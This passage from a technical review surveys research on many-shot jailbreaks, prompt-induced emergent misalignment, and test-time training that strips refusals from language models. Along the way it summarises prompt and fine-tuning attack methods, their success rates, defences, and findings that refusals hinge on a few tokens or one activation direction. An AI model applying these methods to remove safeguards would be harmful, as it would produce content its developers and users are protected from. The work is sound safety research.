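In another invented case, suppose the prior probability of complying is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1.5. The odds become roughly even after 17 examples. If more safety training cuts the prior to 1 in a million, the attacker needs only 34. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) states a theorem that, under its assumptions, the number of harmful examples that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the model's initial safety. Safe examples have a similar effect in the opposite direction.

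Arora and colleagues tested their formula on seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. They also compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-trained version, whose training included safety training. The instruction-trained version had a lower prior on unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the estimated probability that it was doing the unsafe task still rose to its maximum. They conclude that instruction training changed how readily the model turns to harmful behaviour, rather than its knowledge of that behaviour.

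The Bayesian account is plausible but unproven. On the seven models, the power law and two other formulas fit the data about as well as the Bayesian formula, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula did better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5% (an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law), but only in small models trained on artificial data. Arora and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian.

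If the account is roughly right, TTT might go further than a prompt in two ways. First, a gradient step could raise the prior itself. A prompt only supplies evidence and leaves the prior where safety training put it, so a conversation without the examples starts from the same low odds. Second, training can in principle add new behaviours, though a few steps probably wouldn't add much. A prompt can only bring out behaviours that the model already gives some probability, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. Both points are inferences from the formula, and no experiment in this work has established them.

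### Defences that change the text

The most effective early defence changed the prompt rather than the model. Anil and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 61% on requests involving deception when the prompt contained 205 harmful examples. Adding examples of refusals before the attacker's text lowered the rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the text lowered it to 2%. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had put some mitigations into its own systems and was still examining how much prompt-based methods reduced usefulness.

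Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that one refusal can be enough to counter a many-shot jailbreak if it comes last. Their defence adds a fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's input. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench with 32 harmful examples in the prompt.

| Model | No defence | One refusal at the end |
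|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The defence kept working as the number of harmful examples rose to 256, and it hardly changed how often the two open models refused harmless requests. On one test of over-caution, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.2% of harmless prompts with the defence and 9.0% without it. A competing method, which retrained the model, raised the refusal rate to 28.0%.

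Chen and colleagues report some results inconsistently, so the exact figures are uncertain. They give 63.5% as Llama's result at 32 examples, but elsewhere as its peak, at 64. They also report Qwen's 39.5% at both 32 and 256 examples. The gap between 63.5% and 4.2% is much too large for these inconsistencies to change the conclusion. More importantly, the attacks in the study predate the defence, so we can't tell from the results how it would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

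The effect of a refusal depended mostly on its position in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start and 42.5% when the same refusal came in the middle. This agrees with the earlier results on Claude 2.0, where refusals placed before the attacker's text had little effect and the defence that worked included a warning after that text.

Chen and colleagues explain their results through the implicit updates described in the previous section. On their account, each harmful example acts like a gradient step of malicious fine-tuning, and the refusal acts like a step back. In support, they observe that as the number of harmful examples rises from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of a fixed request moves steadily from the region where harmful prompts usually lie to the region where harmless ones do.

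But the derivation starts from the assumption that the context acts as a gradient step, so it can't be evidence that it does. The position results also fit the account poorly. These models process text from left to right, so a refusal that comes after the request can't change how the model represented the request. And the defence depends almost entirely on order, which a standard gradient step ignores. Perhaps the model gives most weight to the last exchange. The defence works whichever explanation is right, but it doesn't show that many-shot jailbreaking and harmful training are the same process.

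### Can training flatten the slope after all?

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report a more hopeful result for safety training than the 2024 study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them ordinary chat and others attacks that ended with the model recovering and answering properly. They also tried input sanitisation, in which the service removes the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to make up substitutes.

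Both measures flattened the slope on most datasets. On attacks that try to make the model insult the user, fine-tuning moved the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. On one set of harmful questions, with sanitised input, the slope only moved from −0.022 to −0.013. Fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful replies when Ackerman and Panickssery had the models answer after the longest attacks that fit, up to 48 examples. It also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

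The length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement with the 2024 result. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples per prompt, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 49 for harmful questions and 65 for insults. A model trained to recover only from short attacks may not learn to ignore long ones. The two teams also used different models, so this is a guess.

The attack could still work with enough examples, despite the flatter slope. Based on the slope that remained on the harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to succeed again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They note that this is four times the 8,192-token window in their set-up. But Chen and colleagues gave the same model 256 harmful examples, so an attacker could reach that number in practice.

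### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

In the attacks so far, the examples and the final request are both harmful. A prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad behaviour begins to misbehave more broadly. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning models or altering their internal activations. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Afonin and colleagues with showing that examples in a prompt can cause it without any change to the weights. Afonin and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

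Liu and colleagues tested whether reading harmful text is enough to cause the effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers in one condition and as documents to consult in the other. Another model scored the replies, and human raters who didn't know the condition checked a sample.

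Gemini gave misaligned replies 30.6% of the time when financial advice was presented as an assistant's answers, and 0.6% of the time when the same advice was presented as documents. For extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap hardly changed when Liu and colleagues dropped every question that touched on money, danger, health or crime. It also appeared in a test with new questions, including one from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini told them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home when it had seen the assistant-style examples, but when it had seen the documents, it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people.

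The proposed cause is continuation framing, in which the prompt presents the bad advice as behaviour for the model to continue. When Gemini was explicitly asked to continue in the style of the financial documents, misaligned replies rose from 0% to 68%. The same request with sensible advice produced no misaligned replies. So, at least in Gemini, the effect requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

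More examples didn't make the effect stronger. With financial advice, the rate was about 40% at two, four and eight examples, then fell to 27.4% at 16 and 7.8% at 64, as Gemini refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend. But Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples, so the decline may be due to the particular ones they added.

The experiments didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same eight answers, so these rates can't be compared directly with rates from training. The role of framing does suggest one way TTT could be worse. A model that reads bad advice in a prompt can treat it as something to assess, but TTT on worked examples trains the model to produce the answers, as if they were behaviour to continue. Experiments that give both methods the same text could test whether the effect of a few gradient steps on such answers spreads to other topics more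 than the effect of reading them.

A developer can also use framing as a defence. Liu and colleagues attacked Gemini with prompts that told it to continue the bad pattern, and 40% to 56% of its replies were misaligned. When they added a system message identifying the material as untrusted evidence, misaligned replies fell to zero out of 105 in each of four tests. They note that these attacks were fixed, and that an attacker who could adapt to the system message might do better.

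### Models that resist, and the attacks they resist

Other models reacted less to the bad advice than Gemini did. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time after the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues tested these three with only 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one.

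Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect either, even with 128 examples in some tests. Most refused or became incoherent. Nearly all the direct evidence on TTT comes from open-weight models, so the prompt baseline for emergent misalignment in those experiments may be close to zero. The baseline for harmful requests is much higher, at 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attacks on two more recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, still succeed more often as the number of harmful examples increases.

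The success rate of prompt attacks on a single model can also vary widely with the type of attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o without a defence, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests. An attack that escalates over several turns succeeded on 46.0%, and one in which another model conducts the conversation and adapts as it goes succeeded on 89.3%. If TTT raised harmful compliance in such a model to 50%, it would look about five times as dangerous as many-shot jailbreaking but much less dangerous than the adaptive attack.

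## Given the same text, do weight updates weaken refusals more?

Two studies compare weight updates with in-context learning on the same text. Antonelli and colleagues give a model five harmful demonstrations, either in its prompt or as training data. Feng and colleagues send the same messages to two copies of a model, one of which trains on each message as it arrives. The updates raised the average ASR@10 by 84 percentage points in the first study and 22 in the second. Much of the difference between these two increases probably comes from what the models trained on.

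### Five demonstrations, read or trained on

Antonelli and colleagues test seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. For each test request, they draw five demonstrations at random from the other requests. Each demonstration pairs a harmful request with the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant reply, which stop before any harmful content.

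In the ICL condition, the demonstrations appear as earlier turns of the conversation. In the TTT condition, the system trains a LoRA adapter on them for one, two, five or ten gradient steps, and the adapted model then receives only the test request. Training therefore replaces the examples in the prompt, whereas the bracket task in the first section used both. The model responds to each request ten times, and the table gives the ASR@10 in percent.

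| Model | Request alone | Demonstrations in prompt | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 42 | 24 | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 0 | 10 | 28 | 94 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 34 | 82 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
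| Mean | 4.0 | 10.9 | 42.9 | 74.9 | 94.9 | 90.0 |

Reading the demonstrations raised the mean from 4.0% to 10.9%, and five steps of training on them raised it to 94.9%, a gap far too large to be chance. The mean share of harmful responses also differed widely, at 3.8% with ICL and 71.7% after five steps, so the gap doesn't depend on taking the worst of ten attempts.

Five of the models never complied when the demonstrations were in the prompt. Four of those five had complied with one or two of the 50 requests when asked directly, so a few harmful examples may even have made them more likely to refuse, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

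Gemma 7B is the only model that had a higher ASR@10 with ICL (42%, or 21 of 50 requests) than after a single gradient step of TTT (24%, or 12 requests). But it gave more harmful responses in total after that step, 68 out of 500 compared with 46 under ICL. After a second step, TTT scored much higher than ICL on both measures.

Refusals weakened more slowly in the two largest models. After two steps, Qwen3 32B was at 8% and Llama 3 70B at 28%, while every smaller model had reached at least 94%. After five steps, the two large models were at 78% and 94%. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings for these two from smaller models and didn't tune them separately, so their refusals may be easier to weaken than the table suggests.

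Training all the weights weakened refusals faster than LoRA did, though the team had the resources to try it only on the five smaller models. The mean ASR@10 for those models was 15.2% with ICL, 78.4% after one training step and 98.8% after five.

Training on one demonstration was often enough to weaken refusals. After five LoRA steps on one demonstration, the ASR@10 was 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B, the same as with five demonstrations. On Gemma 7B it was 48%, about half the rate with five. Refusals also weakened on topics outside the training data. One test trained all the weights on five demonstrations from a single category, such as cybercrime or harassment, and then tested the model on the other categories. Averaged over four models, almost every pairing of training and test categories gave an ASR@10 above 85%. In Anil and colleagues' prompt attack, demonstrations from a single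 category transferred less easily.

### Did the prompt get a fair chance?

The two conditions used the same text but differed in ways that favoured training. In the prompt, each demonstration ends with the compliant opening and a marker that closes the turn. A model that copied this pattern would write an opening and stop, which counts as safe. In training, Antonelli and colleagues left these markers out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to stop there. They describe the five models with 0% ICL rates as refusing every request, and if so, the markers didn't affect those results. But the markers could have made the ICL rates for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B too low.

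The team also tuned the learning rate and adapter settings for each of the smaller models and each number of steps. They did this tuning with a related attack that trains the model on a compliant opening to the test request itself. They drew the prompt's demonstrations at random and didn't tune them. Because the learning rate differs between the table's columns, the columns don't show successive stages of one training run, and the drop between five and ten steps may come from the lower rates used for longer runs.

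A bigger problem is that five demonstrations make a weak prompt, since many-shot attacks use dozens of examples with complete harmful answers. How much a longer prompt would help depends on the model. In *PANDAS* (2025), a study of many-shot attacks, the plain attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 2% of 50 AdvBench requests with 8 examples and 48% with 64. On Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded on only 8%, even with 128. These rates are lower than those in the previous section, which came from a different collection of requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B 20 demonstrations and got harmful answers to only 2% of 50 AdvBench requests. A longer prompt might therefore close about half the gap on Llama but hardly any of it on these Qwen models.

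The study also doesn't match the two methods on computation, and matching them would make the prompt more effective. As a rough estimate, if each demonstration has 40 tokens, five gradient steps on five demonstrations process 1,000 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so the same computation could read 3,000 tokens. The harmful examples in Ackerman and Panickssery's projection had about 125 tokens each, so 3,000 tokens would hold 24 of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain attack in *PANDAS* succeeded on 10% of requests with 16 examples and 34% with 32. Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model, reached 98% after five steps of TTT. Even allowing for the different models and for the three attempts per request in one study and ten in the other, equal computation probably wouldn't make the prompt as effective as TTT.

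The best prompt attack in Antonelli and colleagues' own study, an optimised jailbreak prompt with no weight updates, came closer, with an ASR@10 of 68% on Llama 3 8B. Adding five steps of TTT on the demonstrations raised this to nearly 100%. So for an attacker who already has a strong prompt, training adds about 30 points on this model, rather than the 98 in the comparison with five demonstrations. A single step of training raised the rate only from 68% to 72%, which is two more requests out of 50.

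### Broken outputs that look like harm

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared when they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measure of its quantity. The second condition is a particular problem for TTT. A model that trains for several steps on a few short texts may overfit and start to repeat itself, or write a compliant opening with nothing useful after it. A judge can mistake such output for harmful compliance. Because a frozen model rarely produces such output, these mistakes would raise the measured rate for TTT but barely change the rate for ICL.

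Antonelli and colleagues' judge, Llama 3 70B, labelled all 50 broken outputs collected from their experiments unsafe. Adding these outputs to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled responses lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. Simple rules, such as checks for repetition, caught 45 of the 50. A second language model, which assesses only whether a response is a real answer, caught all 50 but also rejected some genuine answers that the benchmark had cut short. After the team instructed it to ignore such cuts, overall accuracy was 92.3%. The paper counts a response as a successful attack only if the second model accepts it as a real answer and the judge labels it unsafe.

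The paper also claims that standard judges overestimate attack success by up to 13 points. That number is the drop in the judge's accuracy on a benchmark to which the team had added 50 known failures. It doesn't measure how much higher attack rates would have been without the correction, which depends on how often the trained models break down. The correction is sensible, and the main result doesn't depend on its details. If a third of the responses counted as harmful after five LoRA steps were misjudged, the mean ASR would still be about 48%, compared with 3.8% for ICL.

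The choice of judge can matter far more than that in other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a method that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. On Vicuna, an older open-weight model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed were just the request translated back into English. Antonelli and colleagues' judge is at least instructed to look for specific harmful content.

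### Training on the request alone

Antonelli and colleagues also claim that updates weaken refusals when the attacker supplies no demonstrations. In this self-supervised test, the system trains the model on the harmful request and then gives it the same request. In one respect this is the study's closest comparison, because both copies of the model read the same prompt and only one has trained on it. On their project page, they report that the average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17% with LoRA.

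The 17% figure averages each model's best result across the four step counts. When every model gets the same number of steps, the mean is 12.9% after one step, 9.7% after two, 7.4% after five and 5.7% after ten. An attacker who controls the number of steps and can test the results might get close to 17%. A service that fixes the number for everyone would produce results closer to these lower means.

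Picking the highest of four results also inflates the average even when nothing has changed. If a model's true rate were 4%, and someone tested it four times on 50 fresh requests, the highest of the four results would average about 7%. This can't explain the whole rise, because in the one-step test the three smaller Qwen models reached 26%, 38% and 16% from starting points of 8% or less. The other four models' rates did not rise. The pattern was similar on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours, where the mean rose from 5% before training to about 20% after one step.

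So the update seems to weaken refusals in some small models at some settings. But this test can't establish Antonelli and colleagues' conclusion that test-time training is enough in itself to erode safety, because every model in it trained on a harmful request. The effect may come from the content of the text rather than from the update itself. Separating the two would require training a model on harmless text and then asking it for something harmful, as Feng and colleagues did.

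### A commercial fine-tuning service

The same demonstrations also worked when Antonelli and colleagues used them to train Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120b through Tinker, the fine-tuning service from the first section. The attacks failed with fewer than five training steps. After five steps, ASR@10 was 56% on Qwen3 8B and 86% on gpt-oss-120b. After ten steps, gpt-oss-120b complied at least once with every request, but ASR@10 on Qwen3 8B fell to 2%. Training on the request alone had no effect on either model.

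Qwen3 8B may have collapsed because it was overtrained. On Tinker, the team used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of the number of steps. That is four times the rate they had chosen for ten-step runs of the same model on their own machines. A model that breaks down produces garbled text, which their correction counts as safe.

The attack on Tinker showed that a customer with access to training could remove a large model's refusals for less than two dollars. The test had no ICL condition, so we don't know how much a prompt could have weakened them.

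### The same conversation with and without updates

For each of 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, Feng and colleagues had a separate language model write the twelve messages in advance. The messages move gradually from a harmless question to the harmful request. The updating copy takes one gradient step on each of the first eleven messages and never trains on its own replies or the final request. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

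| Model | ASR@1, frozen | ASR@1, updating | ASR@10, frozen | ASR@10, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |

On average, updates raised ASR@1 by 13 points and ASR@10 by 22.25 points. The prompt baseline is much stronger than in the first study, so updates had less room to raise the success rate. Without updates, the conversations already succeeded on at least half the behaviours with both Qwen models.

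With 100 behaviours, some of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n behaviours is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 5 points for a rate of 50%. If we treat the two sessions as independent samples, Qwen3 8B's gain of 13 points in ASR@1 has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Of the four gains in ASR@1, only Llama's clearly exceeds its margin. All four gains in ASR@10 do, since they range from 16 to 31 points and the margins are about 12. Over the four models, the gains average 13 ± 6 points for ASR@1 and 22 ± 6 for ASR@10.

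These margins are rough. Both sessions use the same behaviours, so a paired test would probably give narrower margins for each model. But the four models also share those behaviours, and if some sets of messages happen to work better with updates, the margins on the averages are too narrow. All ten samples for a behaviour continue a single conversation with a single adapter, so ASR@10 may understate the success of an attacker who starts ten new sessions.

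### Do the updates act through the weights or the conversation?

The updates could increase harmful compliance by changing the weights used to answer the final request, or by changing the model's earlier replies, which are part of the context for that answer. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues took conversations from the frozen and updating sessions of Qwen3 8B and had the model answer the final request with either its original weights or the adapted ones. They also gave it the final request with no conversation before it. Each cell gives ASR@1, then ASR@10, in percent.

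| Conversation before the final request | Original weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen session | 59 / 67 | 66 / 71 |
| From the updating session | 60 / 80 | 73 / 85 |
| None | 1 / 5 | 8 / 35 |

Replacing both the original model's conversation and its weights with those of its updated copy raised ASR@10 by 18 points, from 67% to 85%. Replacing only the conversation, so that the original model received text written by its updated copy, raised it by 13 points. Replacing only the weights raised it by 4, so most of the gain on this measure came through the text. On ASR@1, replacing the conversation alone added 1 point, replacing the weights alone added 7, and replacing both added 14.

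The exact split is uncertain, because 4 or 7 points is well within the margin of error for 100 behaviours. The bottom row is the strongest evidence that the weights matter by themselves. With no conversation in context, the adapted weights raised ASR@10 from 5% to 35%, far more than the margin of error. This supports Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the updates themselves weaken safety. But in a real session, the conversation is also present, and part of the extra harm from TTT comes from the model reading it as ordinary context.

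### Which updates weaken refusals?

To test whether any training would have the same effect, Feng and colleagues continued the conversation as before but updated the model on different text. They tried harmless questions about the same topic, harmful messages written for a behaviour in another category, and unrelated harmless instructions. The table shows the average change from the frozen session across the four models, in percentage points.

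| Text used for the updates | Change in ASR@1 | Change in ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack messages | +13.0 | +22.3 |
| Harmless, same topic | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Harmful, different topic | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Harmless, different topic | −2.5 | −0.3 |

None of the substitutes had a clear effect. In individual models, ASR@10 changed by −11 to +10 points, about what chance would produce. The tests could have missed an average effect of a few points, and the 4.5-point increase for harmful messages on another topic may be real. But at these settings, merely changing the weights doesn't weaken refusals; the update needs text that is both harmful and close to the final request.

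The effect of adapting the weights was similarly narrow. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B harmful requests with no conversation before them. With adapted weights, ASR@1 was 8% on the request that the adaptation session had led up to, and 2.1% on the final requests of the other 99 behaviours. With the original weights, it was 1%.

This is quite different from the first study, where five demonstrations from one category removed refusals in nearly all the others, probably because the demonstrations include the start of a compliant reply. A model that trains on them learns a way to begin its answers that works for any request, whereas a model that trains only on a user's messages gets better at predicting questions about one subject. The studies also differ in their models and training settings, so this explanation is an inference. Training the same model on the same harmful requests with and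 without the compliant openings would test it.

Shuffling the attack messages weakened the attack both with and without weight updates. On Qwen3 8B, for example, the frozen copy's ASR@10 fell from 67% to 43%. But updates still added 19 points on average, nearly as much as with the original order. Gradual escalation therefore seems to matter more for the attack's effect through context than for its effect through weight updates.

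In another variation, the attacker sends the final request at every turn, so the updating copy trains on it eleven times. ASR@10 changed by 2 points or less on three models but rose from 4% to 26% on Llama 3.1 8B. The self-supervised test in the first study, which this variation resembles, gave a similarly uneven result.

### When the attacker can choose the messages

Whether updates help an attacker also depends on which attack they would otherwise use. Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other styles of five-message conversation. One uses analogy, and the other approaches its subject through questions that seem harmless. In both styles, the messages that the model trains on contain no explicit harmful requests.

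Weight updates gave no consistent advantage with either style. Feng and colleagues tested the indirect questions on a separate set of 200 behaviours, where the updating and frozen copies never differed by more than 2.5 points. With the analogies, updates lowered the average ASR@1 by about 5 points. ASR@1 fell from 35% to 23% on Llama 3.1 8B, and ASR@10 fell from 64% to 48% on Gemma 4 E4B.

Some of these results with frozen weights are higher than the corresponding ones for the twelve-message attack. Gemma 4 E4B complied at least once with 64% of the requests under analogies and frozen weights, but with 43% under the twelve-message attack with updates. An attacker who knew this would use the analogies, so the next table reports whichever of these two attacks works better on each model, first against a frozen service and then against an updating one. The figures are ASR@10 in percent.

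| Model | Better attack, frozen | Better attack, updating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 64 | 48 |
| Mean | 62.3 | 67.3 |

The average advantage from updates shrinks from 22 points to 5, which is within the margin of error. For ASR@1, it shrinks from 13 points to 3. Updates still help the attacker on the two Qwen models, make almost no difference on Llama, and hinder the attacker on Gemma.

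Two attacks are too few to show what a determined attacker could achieve under either condition. Feng and colleagues also left out the parts of both attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so that the two copies would receive identical messages. Adaptive versions would probably succeed more often against both copies, but nobody knows which copy would see the larger increase. On this evidence, session-persistent TTT clearly makes one attack stronger, but we can't tell whether it makes the service easier to attack overall. The evidence that TTT adds risk is stronger for a service that lets customers train on their own examples. In that setting, TTT also beat the best prompt that Antonelli and colleagues tried, though they made that comparison only on Llama 3 8B.

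### Small models and unmeasured benefits

Most of the models in these experiments have about 8 billion weights or fewer. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, lost its refusals in the Tinker test, so size alone doesn't protect a model against training on compliant openings. The conversation experiments didn't test any model with more than 8 billion weights. Feng and colleagues also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B can do before they answer. A larger model that reasons about each request might resist the conversation better or learn more from each update, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

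Neither study measured whether its updates improved the model at anything, and Antonelli and colleagues chose their training settings to make attacks work. Their closest test of usefulness used 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as JailbreakBench's harmful ones. They report that refusals of harmless requests consistently fell during training, but their figures are more mixed. After five LoRA steps on the demonstrations, Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell from 12.8% to 0.7%, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 30.0% to 57.8%.

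With the same settings, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to JailbreakBench's harmful requests 61.6% of the time. A model that refuses more than half of the harmless requests and complies with most of the harmful ones would be of little use to a legitimate customer. The judge may have misread some broken replies as refusals. Either way, a provider would have reason to avoid these settings, and attack rates measured with them may overstate the danger of a service tuned for accuracy.

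## Does the size of the update explain the damage?

A few gradient steps of test-time training can do considerable harm, even though they change each weight very little. In the previous section's results, five steps on five short demonstrations removed most refusals. It isn't clear from these results why such small updates have such large effects, or whether even smaller ones would be safe.

### Length and direction

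Think of an update, Δθ, as a list with one number for each weight. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a small update, the log-probability of a response y to a prompt x changes by approximately

Δ log p(y | x) ≈ Δθ · ∇ log p(y | x)

The gradient here is of the log-probability, not the loss. Its dot product with the update equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

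Suppose the gradient of a harmful answer's log-probability has length 3. An update of length 0.1 in the same direction adds 0.3 to the log-probability, which makes the answer about 1.35 times as likely. An update ten times as long, but at right angles to the gradient, adds nothing.

With billions of weights, almost every direction is close to a right angle. In a model with 8 billion weights, the cosine between the gradient and a random direction is typically about 1/√(8 billion), or 1 in 89,000. But test-time training doesn't pick random directions. A gradient step on some text moves the weights by η ∇ log p(text), so the log-probability of the harmful answer changes by about

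η ∇ log p(text) · ∇ log p(y | x)

A small update is therefore dangerous when the gradients for the text and the harmful answer point in similar directions. That could be why training on compliant openings weakened refusals far more widely than training on Feng and colleagues' messages did. Testing this explanation would require measuring the angles between the gradients.

The formula describes log-probabilities, and the attack success rate doesn't change in proportion to them. Suppose a model is 1,000 times more likely to refuse than to comply. An update that adds 5 to the log-odds of complying cuts that ratio to about 7, but a model that always picks the more likely option still refuses every time. Adding another 2 makes it comply. So an update can weaken a model's safety even if the attack success rate afterward is zero.

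The formula is also accurate only for small updates. The gradient changes as the weights move, so ten steps can do much more or much less than ten times the damage of one.

### Why the first steps do so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Without safety training, the pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of harmful requests. When the team made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained versions of both models did differ from the pretrained ones mainly in the first few tokens of their replies.

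This also makes refusals easy to undo. Gradients tend to be large where the training text has a low probability under the model, and in a safety-trained model, answers that begin by complying with a harmful request have a very low probability. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful questions and answers, and the gradients were largest on the first tokens of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, full training on the same data raised the rate to only 4.6%, which is good evidence that those tokens matter most.

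Later work suggests that shallow safety comes from how developers train models and isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with one that presents the examples in stages. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. The resulting models were also more robust to attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply.

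*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful reply continues. The researchers measured this signal by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at various points in the reply and examining the model's internal state at those markers. So a model can keep producing text that it still represents as harmful. An update that weakens refusals may need to break only the link between that representation and the reply.

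### How little of the network refusals need

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the parts of Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. It estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting that weight to zero. Removing about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, but the model kept most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

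Wei and colleagues also removed whole directions from the weight matrices, six of the 4,096 in each, chosen to avoid those that ordinary tasks rely on. The attack success rate rose to 71%, while average accuracy stayed at 58%. The change to each matrix has rank six at most, so it would fit in the rank-64 adapter from the bracket task.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similar weakness in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They found a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing that one direction from the activations disabled refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. A change to the weights can have the same effect. If r is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, subtracting r(rᵀW) from a matrix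 W removes the r component from the matrix's output. This change has rank one, like the patch in the second section.

Recent work suggests that refusal is more complex than the single direction described in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or for lack of ability, and found that they differed. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a shared core, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) cites two related findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Despite this complexity, a low-rank change can still disable much of a model's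 refusal behaviour.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for safety mostly doesn't protect a model. When they trained a model on 50 ordinary instructions and answers, the attack success rate reached 91% whether they froze no weights or the 48% most important for safety. Freezing 67% lowered the rate only to 85%. They suggest that training creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

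The first-order formula gives a simpler reason why freezing might do so little. If the frozen weights account for half of the gradient's squared length, a gradient of length 3 still has length 2.1 over the remaining weights. An update of length 0.1 can still add 0.21 to the log-probability, compared with 0.3 without freezing. Refusals depend on a small number of weights, which may explain why targeted edits to those weights disable refusals, but doesn't fully explain why training does.

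### The safety basin

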